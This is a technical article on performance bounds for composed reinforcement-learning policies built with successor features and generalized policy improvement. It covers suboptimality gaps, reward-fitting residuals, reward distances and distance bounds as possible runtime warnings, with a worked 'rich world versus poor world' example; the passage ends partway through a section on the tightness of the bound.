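# Performance bounds for composed reinforcement-learning policies and their use as runtime warnings

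## How a library of policies is combined for a new task, and how this can fail without a sign

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns from numerical rewards how to act. It learns a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in every situation. Learning a policy from scratch can take thousands or millions of interactions with the environment, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse policies. In one family of methods, the agent keeps a library of policies from earlier tasks and combines them for a new task without further training. The combined policy may perform well or badly on the new task. Several theorems give performance bounds, which are limits on how much less reward the combined policy can earn than the best possible policy. An agent that could compute such a bound while operating might use it as a runtime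 warning, a signal that its library does not suit the current task.

Whether the bounds are good enough to use as runtime warnings depends on how the policies are combined and on a kind of failure that may not show in the agent's behavior.

### Policies and values

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next (the dynamics), a reward for every transition, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π maps each state to an action.

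A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. The return is the discounted sum of all future rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Most of the arithmetic below uses this sum.

The value function V^π(s) gives the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows π. The action-value function Q^π(s, a) gives the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows π. An optimal policy π* has the highest attainable value in every state. V* and Q* denote its value functions.

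If some action in state s has a higher action-value Q^π than the action π takes there, switching to it improves the policy. A classic theorem of Richard Bellman's guarantees that the greedy policy, which always takes the highest-valued action, does at least as well as π in every state. Under standard conditions, an agent that repeatedly evaluates its current policy and then acts greedily on the result reaches an optimal policy. A single round guarantees only that the new policy is no worse than the old one.

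### Scoring an old policy on a new task

An action-value function combines where a policy takes the agent with what the rewards there are worth, so the whole function is out of date when the rewards change. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) separates the two. In its setting, the states, actions, dynamics and discount stay fixed and only the reward varies from task to task. A short list of numbers φ, the reward features, describes each transition. A task's reward is a weighted sum of these features, r = φ·w, where w is the task vector. One of the paper's examples is a producer of goods with a stable production line and unstable prices, for whom only w changes when the prices do.

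Now put r = φ·w into the definition of the action-value. Writing φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ for the features of successive transitions and E for the expectation under π,

Q^π(s, a) = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w = ψ^π(s, a)·w.

The weights are the same at every step, so they can be factored out of the sum. This leaves the successor features, ψ^π(s, a), which are the expected discounted sum of reward features under the policy and do not include the task vector w. The agent can learn them with ordinary reinforcement-learning methods because they obey the same recursion as a value function, with the features in place of the reward. If the agent knows w, it can then score an old policy on a new task without new experience, by multiplying each successor feature by its weight and adding the results.

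*Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020), an article for general readers, illustrates this with a commute. One known route to the office has length 4 and passes a café with coffee rated 3 and food rated 5. A commuter who minds distance one and a half times as much as they value coffee, and who has already eaten, values the route at (−1.5 × 4) + (1 × 3) + (0 × 5) = −3. On a hungry day, the weight on food rises from 0 to 1, and the commuter can calculate the route's new value, 2, without walking it again.

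### Generalized policy improvement

Suppose the library holds policies π₁ to πₙ with their successor features, and a new task vector w arrives. Generalized policy improvement (GPI) is the rule

π(s) = argmax over a of [ max over i of ψ^{πᵢ}(s, a)·w ].

In each state, the agent scores every action by the best return it could get by taking that action and following a single library policy from then on. It takes the action with the highest score. It repeats this comparison in the next state, so it can switch between library policies along the way. In the commuting example, a commuter who knows three routes can start along one of them to café A, then switch there to another that continues to café B. The commuter can therefore walk the best route for that day's preferences even though it is none of the three known routes.

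Barreto and colleagues proved that the GPI policy is no worse than any library policy, from any state and after any first action: Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^{πᵢ}(s, a), where all the values are for the new task. With exact values the proof is short. Let Q_max(s, a) stand for the largest library value. For any library policy πᵢ, the value Q^{πᵢ}(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever πᵢ does next. Replace that continuation by Q_max at the action GPI picks in the next state. The total cannot fall, because Q_max is at least as large as Q^{πᵢ} everywhere and GPI picks the action where Q_max is largest. So one step under GPI, with Q_max as the estimate of everything after it, is worth at least Q_max(s, a). Repeating the argument pushes the estimate further and further into the future, where discounting shrinks it to nothing, and what is left is the return of the GPI policy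 itself. (The theorem also has a version for learned, inexact values, which subtracts a penalty proportional to the error.)

The guarantee holds for any library policies, as long as their values are correct for the new reward and each policy depends only on the current state. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the guarantee for new task vectors that are weighted sums of the library's task vectors, but the theorem does not require this. *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (2022) shows why dependence on the current state alone matters, with small counterexamples in which the library policy's behaviour depends on its history and the greedy policy does worse than the original.

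The guarantee also requires fixed dynamics and a single decision maker. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, studied cooperating teams in which each agent applies GPI to its own library. They proved that for every team size of two or more, there are tasks where the result is strictly worse than every policy in the library. Each agent's stored values are accurate only if its teammates keep behaving as they did in training, so the values are out of date once the teammates recombine their own policies. The discussion below concerns a single agent in an unchanging environment, where the guarantee holds.

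### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem compares the GPI policy with the policies in the library, not with the optimal policy for the new task. The GPI policy can therefore match the best policy in a poor library and still fall far below what the environment allows. This can happen because GPI performs only one round of improvement. It evaluates the old policies, acts greedily once, and never evaluates the resulting policy. Barreto and colleagues write that "the GPI policy will not always find the best route". The commuter in their example would never go from café A to café B without already knowing some route that joins them.

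*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) measures the loss from using GPI on a new task as the value of the optimal policy minus the value of the policy the agent follows. This difference, called the suboptimality gap, is never negative, and it is zero when the composed policy is optimal. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) repeats the point that GPI alone does not close the gap.

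The size of the gap depends on the library, and in extreme cases it can be large even when the reward features are good. In *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), Barreto, Borsa and colleagues trained an agent to collect objects in a three-dimensional room, with each task rewarding particular types of object. They then asked what would happen if every training reward were negative. The task vectors would still span the same space of rewards, so the agent could express the same new tasks. But standing still would be optimal for every training task, so the library would be of very little use to GPI on a new task that made the objects desirable.

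The agent still acts in this situation, because an argmax over a finite list of actions always returns one of them, even if every score is low and a library with other policies might have produced higher scores. The rule has no way to reject every action. Below, "silent approximation" means acting on a composed policy that falls short of the intended task, with no signal that it does.

GPI can still work well. With its actual, positively rewarded training tasks, the agent in the 2018 paper did well on new tasks that included penalties, which it had never met. In the 2020 article, an agent with only two policies, one for seeking coffee and one for seeking food on a 10 × 10 grid, could immediately handle the task of collecting coffee while avoiding food. An agent that learned this task from scratch started far behind but eventually did better. The experimenters could see this gap because they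 had trained the second agent for comparison, but there is normally no such agent during operation. The problem also affects some newer methods, which learn the reward features and a continuum of policies together and select a policy directly from a description of the reward. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) points out that this selection can be systematically suboptimal and adds an adaptation step to compensate.

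### Two worlds that look alike

A small example shows the difficulty precisely. Let γ = 0.9. The agent has three actions in the start state. Action A leads to a loop that gives reward features (1, 0) at every step, including the first. Action B leads to a similar loop that gives (0, 1). Action C gives (0, 0) and leads to a hallway, from which the agent can enter the A loop, the B loop or a third loop. Once the agent enters a loop, it can never leave.

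This environment has two versions, which differ only in the third loop. That loop gives a reward of (0.8, 0.8) per step in the rich world and (0.3, 0.3) in the poor world.

The library holds the optimal policies for the task vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The policy for (1, 0) takes A at the start, and it would also enter the A loop from the hallway, because 1 per step is more than either 0.8 or 0.3. The policy for (0, 1) does the same with B. Each policy is therefore the same in both worlds. The new task is (0.5, 0.5), which weights the two features equally.

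GPI now scores the start actions. Entering the A loop has successor features (10, 0) and entering the B loop has (0, 10), so each has a value of 5 on the new task. The score for C is calculated as if the agent will follow one of the library policies from the hallway, which gives one step without reward and then the A or B loop. The successor features are therefore (9, 0) or (0, 9), with a value of 4.5 either way. The agent takes A or B, depending on how it breaks the tie, and gets a return of 5.

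In the rich world, the agent was wrong to skip the detour to the third loop. That loop is worth 0.8 per step on the new task, or 8 from the hallway and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 from the start. In the poor world, the same detour is worth 2.7, and the agent was right to skip it.

| | Rich world | Poor world |
|---|---|---|
| Third loop pays per step | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.3) |
| GPI scores for A, B and C | 5, 5, 4.5 | 5, 5, 4.5 |
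| Return GPI earns | 5 | 5 |
| Return from C and then the third loop | 7.2 | 2.7 |
| Optimal return | 7.2 | 5 |
| Suboptimality gap | 2.2 | 0 |

The improvement guarantee holds in both columns because the GPI policy and each library policy have a value of 5 from the start. But in the rich world, the agent misses about 30 percent of the attainable return.

*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) tested nearly the same layout in simulation, in what it calls "tricky" tasks. The locations give rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), the library contains a policy for each feature, and the new task weights the two features equally. The experiments used a variant of GPI for objectives that add an entropy bonus to the reward, which favours varied behaviour. GPI performed poorly on a small grid. With a point mass steered around a plane, it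 did significantly worse than the methods that found the shared target, and with a jointed arm it mostly reached for one of the two partial solutions. But a simulated four-legged "ant" with the same kind of reward layout almost always went to the shared target, which was optimal. The results also depended noticeably on the weight of the entropy bonus. GPI failed on some bodies and succeeded on another even though the rewards and task vectors were alike, which makes the failure hard to predict from the task description alone.

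People seem to reuse strategies in a similar way. Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, had 38 participants choose among four cities, each with a fixed haul of three kinds of gem, while the gems' market prices changed from trial to trial. The hauls correspond to successor features and the prices to the task vector. Two of the cities were always best in training, and the other two were best in the test tasks, where participants got no feedback. Participants still chose the cities that had been best in training on about 69 percent of test trials, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. However, reusing these choices well would have lost little reward. Calculations from the study's hauls and prices show that an ideal chooser would average 180 per test trial and a perfect reuser of the training choices 165. Participants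 averaged 147, and random choice would average about 77. A warning triggered by every departure from the optimum would have gone off on most test trials, often over small losses, so a useful warning needs some estimate of the size of the loss.

### What a warning would have to use

In both worlds, an agent at the start state sees the same new task vector, the same library task vectors and the same GPI scores. The distance from the new task to the nearest library task, which is the main ingredient of the best-known loss theorem, is also the same, at about 0.71. A warning based on any of these alone will therefore go off in both worlds or in neither, giving either a false alarm in the poor world or a miss in the rich one.

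Observing the rewards does not reveal the failure either. In both worlds the agent predicts a return of 5 and then collects 0.5 at every step, as predicted, so a monitor that compares predicted with actual rewards would find no discrepancy. The values GPI uses are correct, but they describe only the library policies, and the failure involves a policy outside the library.

To distinguish the two worlds, a warning has to compare the 5 that the agent can deliver with an estimate of what is attainable, or an upper limit on it, and that figure has to depend on the third loop. The information may well already be stored, because successor features cover every action in every state, including actions that the policy would not take. For entering the third loop from the hallway, they are (8, 8) in the rich world and (3, 3) in the poor one. These are worth 8 and 3 on the new task, compared with 5 for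 either of the other loops. If the agent were in the rich hallway, GPI would correctly pick the third loop. The error happens one step earlier, at the start, where the score for C depends on what the old policies would do in the hallway rather than on what the GPI policy would do.

In this example, a check that looked past the start state into the hallway could find the difference, but it would need to know where C leads. It would also need those two stored entries to be right. Neither library policy ever enters the third loop, so the entries are only as accurate as the exploration during training allowed.

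## Checking that the intended task can be expressed in the library's reward features

In the rich and poor worlds, the agent received the new task as a task vector, (0.5, 0.5). In practice, an agent usually starts from something else, such as a reward function written in code, a batch of situations that someone has scored, or a reward signal that comes in as it acts. It has to turn this into a task vector before it can use GPI. If no task vector reproduces the intended reward, the agent works on a slightly different task, and measuring its performance on that task will not reveal the difference.

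### Fitting the task vector

The usual method is least squares. The agent takes a sample of transitions with known features φ and rewards r, and picks as ŵ the weight vector w that minimizes the average of (r − φ·w)². The reward residual on each transition is r − φ·ŵ. If the residual is zero on every transition, the reward lies in the span of the features, meaning some weighting of them reproduces it exactly.

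Whether a reward can be expressed depends on both the reward and the features. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that you can express any single reward function by using it as a feature with a weight of 1. But a library only has the features it was trained on.

When the agent receives the true reward during operation, it can fit ŵ as it goes. The 2018 algorithm of Barreto and colleagues computes the error r − φ·ŵ after every transition and adjusts ŵ to reduce it. A monitor can use the same error without extra computation. It would still miss the failure in the rich world. It detects a reward that the features cannot express, but only on transitions the agent has already made.

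### Three kinds of new task

The object-collecting room in the 2018 experiments contains televisions, balls, hats and balloons. A task is a list of four numbers, one reward for each kind of object. Suppose the library holds four policies, each trained to collect one kind.

A task that gives a reward of 0.5 for televisions and 0.5 for balls is a non-negative combination of library tasks. This is the most favourable case, because the stored values give both upper and lower bounds on the new task's optimal value.

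A task that gives a reward of 1 for televisions and −1 for balls needs a negative weight. The features still reproduce the reward exactly, and the agent can still evaluate its old policies on the task. However, none of those policies learned to avoid balls, and the upper limit on performance is harder to obtain.

A task that gives more reward for hats near the window than for hats by the door is outside the span of the features. The features count objects but do not record their locations, so every choice of ŵ leaves a residual.

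The agent can distinguish these cases with two small fits. It first fits ŵ to the reward and checks the residual, then searches for non-negative weights that make the weighted sum of the library's task vectors equal ŵ. The search has to restrict the weights to non-negative values from the start, since one task can have several decompositions. If the library contains (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), an unrestricted solver could express the task (1, 1, 0, 0) as twice the last vector minus the other two, even though the task doesn't need negative weights.

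A task can also lie in the span of the features without being any combination of the library's tasks. For example, the features might count balloons even though no policy was trained on a task that rewards them. The successor features still score the old policies correctly on such a task, but bounds that combine the library's tasks do not apply.

### What a residual can cost

Let δ be the largest absolute residual over all transitions. The fitted reward differs from the intended reward by at most δ at each step, so any policy's values on the two tasks differ by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

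Now compare π*, the best policy for the intended reward, with π̂, the best policy for the fitted one. Scoring π* on the fitted reward instead of the intended one lowers its value by at most δ/(1 − γ). On the fitted reward, π̂ does at least as well as π*. Scoring π̂ on the intended reward again lowers its value by at most δ/(1 − γ). Therefore

V^π*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2δ/(1 − γ),

where both values are for the intended reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same kind of argument to bound the loss from optimizing one reward function in place of another.

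With γ = 0.99 and a largest residual of 0.05, the bound is 2 × 0.05/0.01 = 10. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 100. So an error of a twentieth of the reward range at each step can reduce the return by up to a tenth of that maximum.

A composed policy is usually not optimal even for the fitted reward. If its suboptimality gap on the fitted task is g, the same steps show that its gap on the intended task is at most g + 2δ/(1 − γ). Barreto and colleagues proved a version of this for GPI, with a bound of 2/(1 − γ) times the sum of the largest residual, the largest reward difference between the fitted task and the nearest library task, and the value error. The residual term therefore adds to whatever gap the later bounds give.

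The worst case can happen. Suppose an agent chooses between two endless loops, one with a reward of 0.55 per step and the other with 0.45, and its only feature equals 1 in both. With equal numbers of samples from each loop, least squares fits a reward of 0.5 everywhere, and the largest residual is 0.05. The loops then look equally good to the agent, and if it picks the worse one, its return is 45 instead of 55, a loss of exactly 10.

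The loss is usually smaller than the bound. In a task that never ends, a residual that is the same on every transition causes no loss, since it changes every policy's return by the same amount. An agent can therefore tighten the bound by replacing 2δ with the difference between the highest and lowest residuals.

The 2018 experiments also suggest that the bound is pessimistic. Barreto and colleagues retrained their agent on four tasks that could only express rewards in which hats and balloons had equal value, then tested it on tasks where their values differed. For a task with a reward of 1 for hats and −1 for balloons, a fit that averages the two leaves a residual of 1, and with γ = 0.99 the formula gives an upper bound of 200 on the loss. The agent did worse on some test tasks, but the effect was generally not strong. The formula counts residuals at every step, although in that room they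 only matter when the agent picks something up.

### Why a good average fit is not enough

Least squares minimizes the average squared residual, but the bound depends on the largest absolute residual, which can be much larger than the root-mean-square residual. Suppose the intended reward includes a penalty of −10 on one transition in 10,000, no feature represents that penalty, and the fit is otherwise perfect. The root-mean-square residual is then only √(100/10,000) = 0.1, while the largest absolute residual is 10.

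Putting the average residual of 0.1 into the formula with γ = 0.99 gives 20, which is not a valid bound. An agent that crosses the penalized transition every ten steps loses about 100, and one that crosses it at every step loses 1,000. The valid calculation uses the largest residual, 10, and gives 2,000, or 1,000 with the tighter version. Returns in this example can only range from −1,000 to 100, so even the tighter bound rules out very little. The largest residual therefore detects a problem that the average misses, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of the problem's size.

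The maximum residual is also hard to measure. If the penalty occurs in one in 10,000 transitions, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 37 percent chance of containing no example of it, and both the average and the largest measured residual are then zero. A policy that heads straight for the fitted reward may nevertheless often make transitions that are rare in the data. A computed maximum is a guarantee only if it covers every transition the agent could make, which is feasible on a small grid but not in a room seen through a camera.

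### Reward distances with guarantees

A large residual can also be a false alarm, because quite different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change which policy is best. Neither does potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. In the discounted sum along a path, these additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every policy. A shaping bonus for progress may therefore create a large residual without changing the best policy.

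Researchers who study learned rewards have built distances that ignore such changes. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first, EPIC. It converts each reward function to a standard form in which shaping cancels out, computes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, and returns √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

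EPIC has a regret bound, which limits how much reward an agent loses by optimizing one reward function when the other is the true one. The loss is at most 16K/(1 − γ) times the size of the true reward times the EPIC distance between the two reward functions. K measures how poorly the chosen distribution covers the transitions that the two optimal policies make. With uniform coverage, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For a grid with 100 states and 4 actions, that is 40,000, and with γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 64 million. Restricting coverage to the 400 moves possible in a deterministic grid reduces the multiplier to 640,000. The bound proves that the loss goes to zero as the distance does, but it is too loose for setting an alarm threshold.

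STARC, a later family of distances, has a stronger guarantee. These distances also ignore differences in how a reward is spread over the possible next states when its expected value stays the same. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) proved that the distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, measured as a fraction of the range between the best and worst possible returns. A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means that some pair of policies would produce a large loss. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, a variant of EPIC that accounts for the environment's dynamics.

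These distances could be useful when someone assigns a task. If the intended reward exists as code, a designer can compare it with φ·ŵ directly, and a shaped reward will no longer look like a misfit. But the calculation is demanding:

| Distance | What it takes to compute |
|---|---|
| EPIC | Both reward functions, and a distribution that covers the plausible transitions |
| DARD | The same, plus the environment's dynamics |
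| STARC | Both reward functions, samples from the dynamics, and the value function of a fixed policy under each reward |

These distances share the difficulty that samples may cover only a small part of the possible transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that a 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. The rewards of the others may be unknown or undefined, and these gaps distort EPIC and DARD. Their distance, SRRD, adds correction terms to cope with sparse samples. They avoid STARC's value functions because computing them can take about as much computation as learning a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid.

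Estimation error also makes it hard to set a threshold. When Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance for a simulated robot arm, they got about 0.9 between a reward and a shaped version of it, although the true distance is zero. The opposite reward scored 1.7. They suspect the error arises because the estimate adds up absolute values, so noise can only increase it. The estimates ranked the candidates correctly, which is enough for choosing between rewards, but an alarm set at 0.5 would have gone off for a perfect match. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that almost all pairs of reward functions lie near 0.5 on a STARC scale from 0 to 1, so a middling distance is what to expect from two unrelated rewards.

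All of these distances can miss rare errors. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this with a reward they called Mirage, which matches the true reward in a maze everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. On data from random movement, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017, smaller than the 0.069 for a reward learned from preference comparisons. On data from an expert, who never goes near the spot, the distance was 0.00005, the same as the estimate for the true reward compared with itself. Yet agents trained on Mirage earned an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward and −5.6 for those trained on the preference-based reward. Mirage's distance was large (0.397) only on a mixture of random and expert data.

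A 2025 survey, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommends reward distances for offline evaluation with data that include the true rewards. Offline use also seems right here, because reward distances can screen a task before the agent starts, but they require too much computation and depend too heavily on coverage to run while it acts.

### How behavioural foundation models infer tasks

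The fitting step has become more important with behavioural foundation models, which learn a continuum of policies in advance, because the fitted task vector alone determines which policy runs. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) describes the usual fit as a projection of the reward onto the span of the features, which is least squares again. If the reward is in the span and training was perfect, the resulting policy is optimal.

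In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) studied rewards outside the span. Their theorem sharpens the bound derived above. The suboptimality gap is at most the largest residual times the sum, over all states, of the absolute difference between the discounted number of visits made by π* and by π̂.

A policy's value is the sum, over states, of its discounted visits multiplied by the reward. The gap between the values of π* and π̂ therefore has two parts. The first is the difference between their values on the fitted reward, which cannot favour π* because π̂ is optimal for that reward. The second is the sum of the differences in visits multiplied by the residuals. Each policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the absolute differences add up to at most 2/(1 − γ), which proves the earlier bound. If the two policies share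 90 percent of their visits, then with the same residual of 0.05 at γ = 0.99 the gap can be at most 1 instead of 10. The agent does not know which states the optimal policy visits, so it cannot calculate this smaller bound, and a warning has to assume the worst case.

Tu and colleagues used the theorem to motivate a different fit, called BLS. Least squares mainly fits the majority of states, so when high-reward states are rare, it can give them lower fitted rewards than ordinary states. BLS starts from the least-squares vector and adjusts it for 500 steps, raising the lowest fitted rewards among the high-reward states and reducing the highest among the rest, with a penalty for moving too far from the original fit. This takes about a second and is done once, before the task begins.

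BLS raised the average success rate from 28.7 percent with plain least squares to 35.1 percent across nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks and five kinds of learned features. Two methods that adjust the task vector over 20 practice episodes with reward labels did worse than least squares, at 20.8 and 27.7 percent. The method of *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* works with only one of the five kinds of features. With those features it reached 40.2 percent, compared with 40.8 for least squares and 44.8 for BLS. On tasks with dense rewards, BLS improved results on 18 of 20 control tasks and 42 of 45 humanoid motions.

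These results count against using the average residual as a warning. The least-squares vector has, by definition, the smallest possible mean squared residual on the sample. The BLS vector produces better behaviour even though its fit is no better on average, and normally worse. An alarm based on the average would therefore rate the least-squares vector as safer, although it fails more often.

Some of the remaining failures have causes other than the fit. For one type of feature, Tu and colleagues also trained policies that receive the goal directly, so there is no task vector to infer. These policies succeeded 37.7 percent of the time, compared with 31.1 percent for least squares and 39.1 percent for BLS. More than half of their attempts failed even without a fitting step, so a small residual does not guarantee success.

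### Do richer features solve the problem?

Adding features can shrink the residual, perhaps enough to bring almost any reward close to the span. In the penalty example, the residual would vanish if the features included an indicator for the penalized transition.

Tu and colleagues tested the general version. They trained one kind of features at six sizes on a maze task and kept the number of reward samples fixed:

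| Number of features | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with least squares (%) | 70.9 | 74.3 | 59.2 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 22.0 |
| Success with BLS (%) | 84.7 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.6 | 82.7 |

Performance with least squares peaked at 50 features and then collapsed. More features can reproduce more rewards, but they also create more ways for a fit to match a sample while being wrong in the important states. Performance fell much less when BLS was used with the same features, which suggests that the policies were still usable and that the least-squares fit led to poor choices among them. These results come from a single maze and one kind of feature, so the peak at 50 is unlikely to be general.

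Similarly, *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) reports that dense task representations produce a fitted reward with little contrast between the goal and its surroundings. A penalty that lowers the effective number of dimensions improved results in almost every domain tested.

When a feature is added to an existing library, the stored policies have no successor features for it, so the agent also has to evaluate each policy again before scoring it on the new task. Even then, none of the policies will have learned to seek or avoid what the new feature represents, just as the all-negative training tasks would have taught the 2018 agent nothing about collecting objects.

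The other version of the reply is to learn the reward from people, so that it includes things nobody thought to write down. In experiments by Gleave and colleagues, rewards learned from direct labels and from preference comparisons both led to nearly expert performance. Two rewards learned from demonstrations led to returns of −27.3 and −30.7, even though the policies trained alongside them had returns of about −5 in the same maze, so good performance during training had hidden a bad reward. Skalse and colleagues explain that testing a learned reward on held-out data is not enough to rule out such problems, because optimizing the reward takes the agent to situations that the test data did not cover.

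### The encoded reward and the intended one

A learned reward also shifts any mismatch with the intended task to a step that the residual doesn't measure. The intended task first becomes a reward function or a set of scores, and the fit then turns this into a task vector. The residual measures only what is lost in the fit.

Suppose a household robot has features for dishes delivered, distance covered and energy used, and its owner would like it to be quiet at night. If nobody writes a noise term into the reward, the features reproduce the reward exactly and the residual is zero. Every bound in the following sections takes φ·ŵ as the task, so even tight bounds give no warning about a preference missing from the task vector. They could all be zero while the robot makes noise at night. Skalse and colleagues cite a result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that optimizing a reward which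 omits some relevant features can, under certain assumptions, be arbitrarily bad.

Outside benchmarks, a true reward is rarely available for comparison. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several rewards learned by different techniques or from different data, and trusting those that agree. This helps with mistakes that differ between models, but not with the noise if none of the data include it.

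The owner could also score some of the robot's actual behavior. A low score for a noisy delivery gives the agent a new value of r, and its difference from φ·ŵ appears in the residual like any other misfit. This check requires someone to be awake to give the score.

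## How far the new task is from the library: the distance bound

The library's policies may perform badly on a new task even if its task vector fits the intended reward. The check that needs the least computation is to measure how far the new vector lies from the library's task vectors. If one is close, the stored policy for that task should be nearly right for the new one. Barreto and colleagues made this idea precise in the paper that introduced successor features.

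Let w be the new task vector and w₁ to wₙ the library's. Let φmax be the length of the longest feature vector on any transition, and ε the value error, meaning the largest error in the library's learned values on the new task. For the GPI policy π, every state s and every first action a,

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (φmax · minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε).

Both values are for the new task, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. This limit, called the distance bound, also applies to the suboptimality gap V*(s) − V^π(s).

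An agent can compute the distance quickly, with one subtraction and one vector length for each library task. φmax is easy to find for some features, such as indicators of events that never coincide, where it equals 1. With learned features, the agent has to take a maximum over all transitions, which is as hard as finding the largest reward residual. The bound has a single value for the whole task, so the agent can use it to raise an alarm when it receives the task, but not to detect when it moves from safe states to doubtful ones.

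### Why the bound holds

The proof compares the new task with one library task wⱼ and picks the best j at the end. Let δ be the largest difference between the two tasks' rewards over all transitions.

The bound on the loss from a reward residual also applies when the library task's reward replaces the fitted one. Let πⱼ be the library's optimal policy for wⱼ. On the new task, πⱼ falls short of the optimum by at most 2δ/(1 − γ), from any state and after any first action.

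By the improvement guarantee, the GPI policy does at least as well as πⱼ when the values are exact. With a value error of ε, one action's value may be ε too high and a better action's value ε too low. If this happens at every step, it can lower the return by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). The gap is therefore at most 2(δ + ε)/(1 − γ).

The last step replaces δ with a distance. The reward difference on a transition is φ·(w − wⱼ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths, so δ ≤ φmax‖w − wⱼ‖. Since this holds for every library task, the agent can use the nearest one.

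Before the Cauchy–Schwarz step, the bound is 2(δ + ε)/(1 − γ). This reward form is never larger than the distance bound, but it requires the largest reward difference over all transitions, which is harder to obtain than a distance between two short lists of numbers. Barreto and colleagues kept the reward form in their 2018 paper, where they added the term for rewards outside the span of the features.

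The proof assumes that πⱼ is optimal for its own task. If training stopped early and πⱼ's value on that task is up to g below optimal, the same steps add g to the bound. This correction is needed even when the value estimates for πⱼ are exact.

### The bound in the rich and poor worlds

In both worlds of the earlier example, the new task (0.5, 0.5) lies √0.5 ≈ 0.71 from each library task. The values are exact and γ is 0.9, so the bound is 20 × φmax × 0.71, where φmax is the length of the longest feature vector. That length is 1.13 in the rich world, for the vector (0.8, 0.8), and 1 in the poor world.

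| | Rich world | Poor world |
|---|---|---|
| Distance bound | 16.0 | 14.1 |
| Reward form | 10 | 10 |
| Highest value attainable from any state | 8 | 5 |
| True gap at the start | 2.2 | 0 |

No reward on the new task is negative, so an agent in the rich world can lose at most 8. A limit of 16 therefore doesn't exclude any possible loss, and neither does the limit of 14.1 in the poor world.

The rich world has the higher bound only because its φmax is larger. If the poor world's hallway also led to a fourth loop with features (0.8, −0.8), that world's φmax would rise to 1.13 and its bound to 16.0. No policy would change, because the loop earns no reward on the new task and is not the best choice on either library task.

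The fourth loop would raise the reward form to 16 as well, because it increases the largest reward difference from 0.5 to 0.8. Without that loop, the reward form is the same in both worlds. The difference between the new task and the library task (1, 0) is the vector (−0.5, 0.5), which changes the reward by 0.5 on the A and B loops. The third loop is the only part of the environment that differs between the two worlds, but the vector's two components cancel there in both worlds, so the loop adds nothing to δ.

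The theorem of Tu and colleagues adds up reward differences weighted by differences in visits, and this sum does differ between the rich and poor worlds. In the rich world, the library policy makes 10 discounted visits to the A loop, where the rewards differ by 0.5, while the optimal policy spends its time where the rewards are the same. The sum is 5, compared with a true gap of 2.2. In the poor world, entering the A loop is also optimal for the new task, so the two policies can make the same visits and the sum is 0. As before, the agent cannot calculate the sum without knowing the optimal policy.

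### Nearly exact in the worst case, loose almost everywhere else

People call a bound tight when some environment comes close to reaching it, and by that standard the distance bound is very tight. One such environment has two endless loops, X and Y. From the start, the agent can enter X directly or go through a hallway that gives no reward and leads to either loop. In the old task, both loops give a reward of δ per step, and the single stored policy always enters X. In the new task, X gives just above 0 per step and Y gives 2δ.

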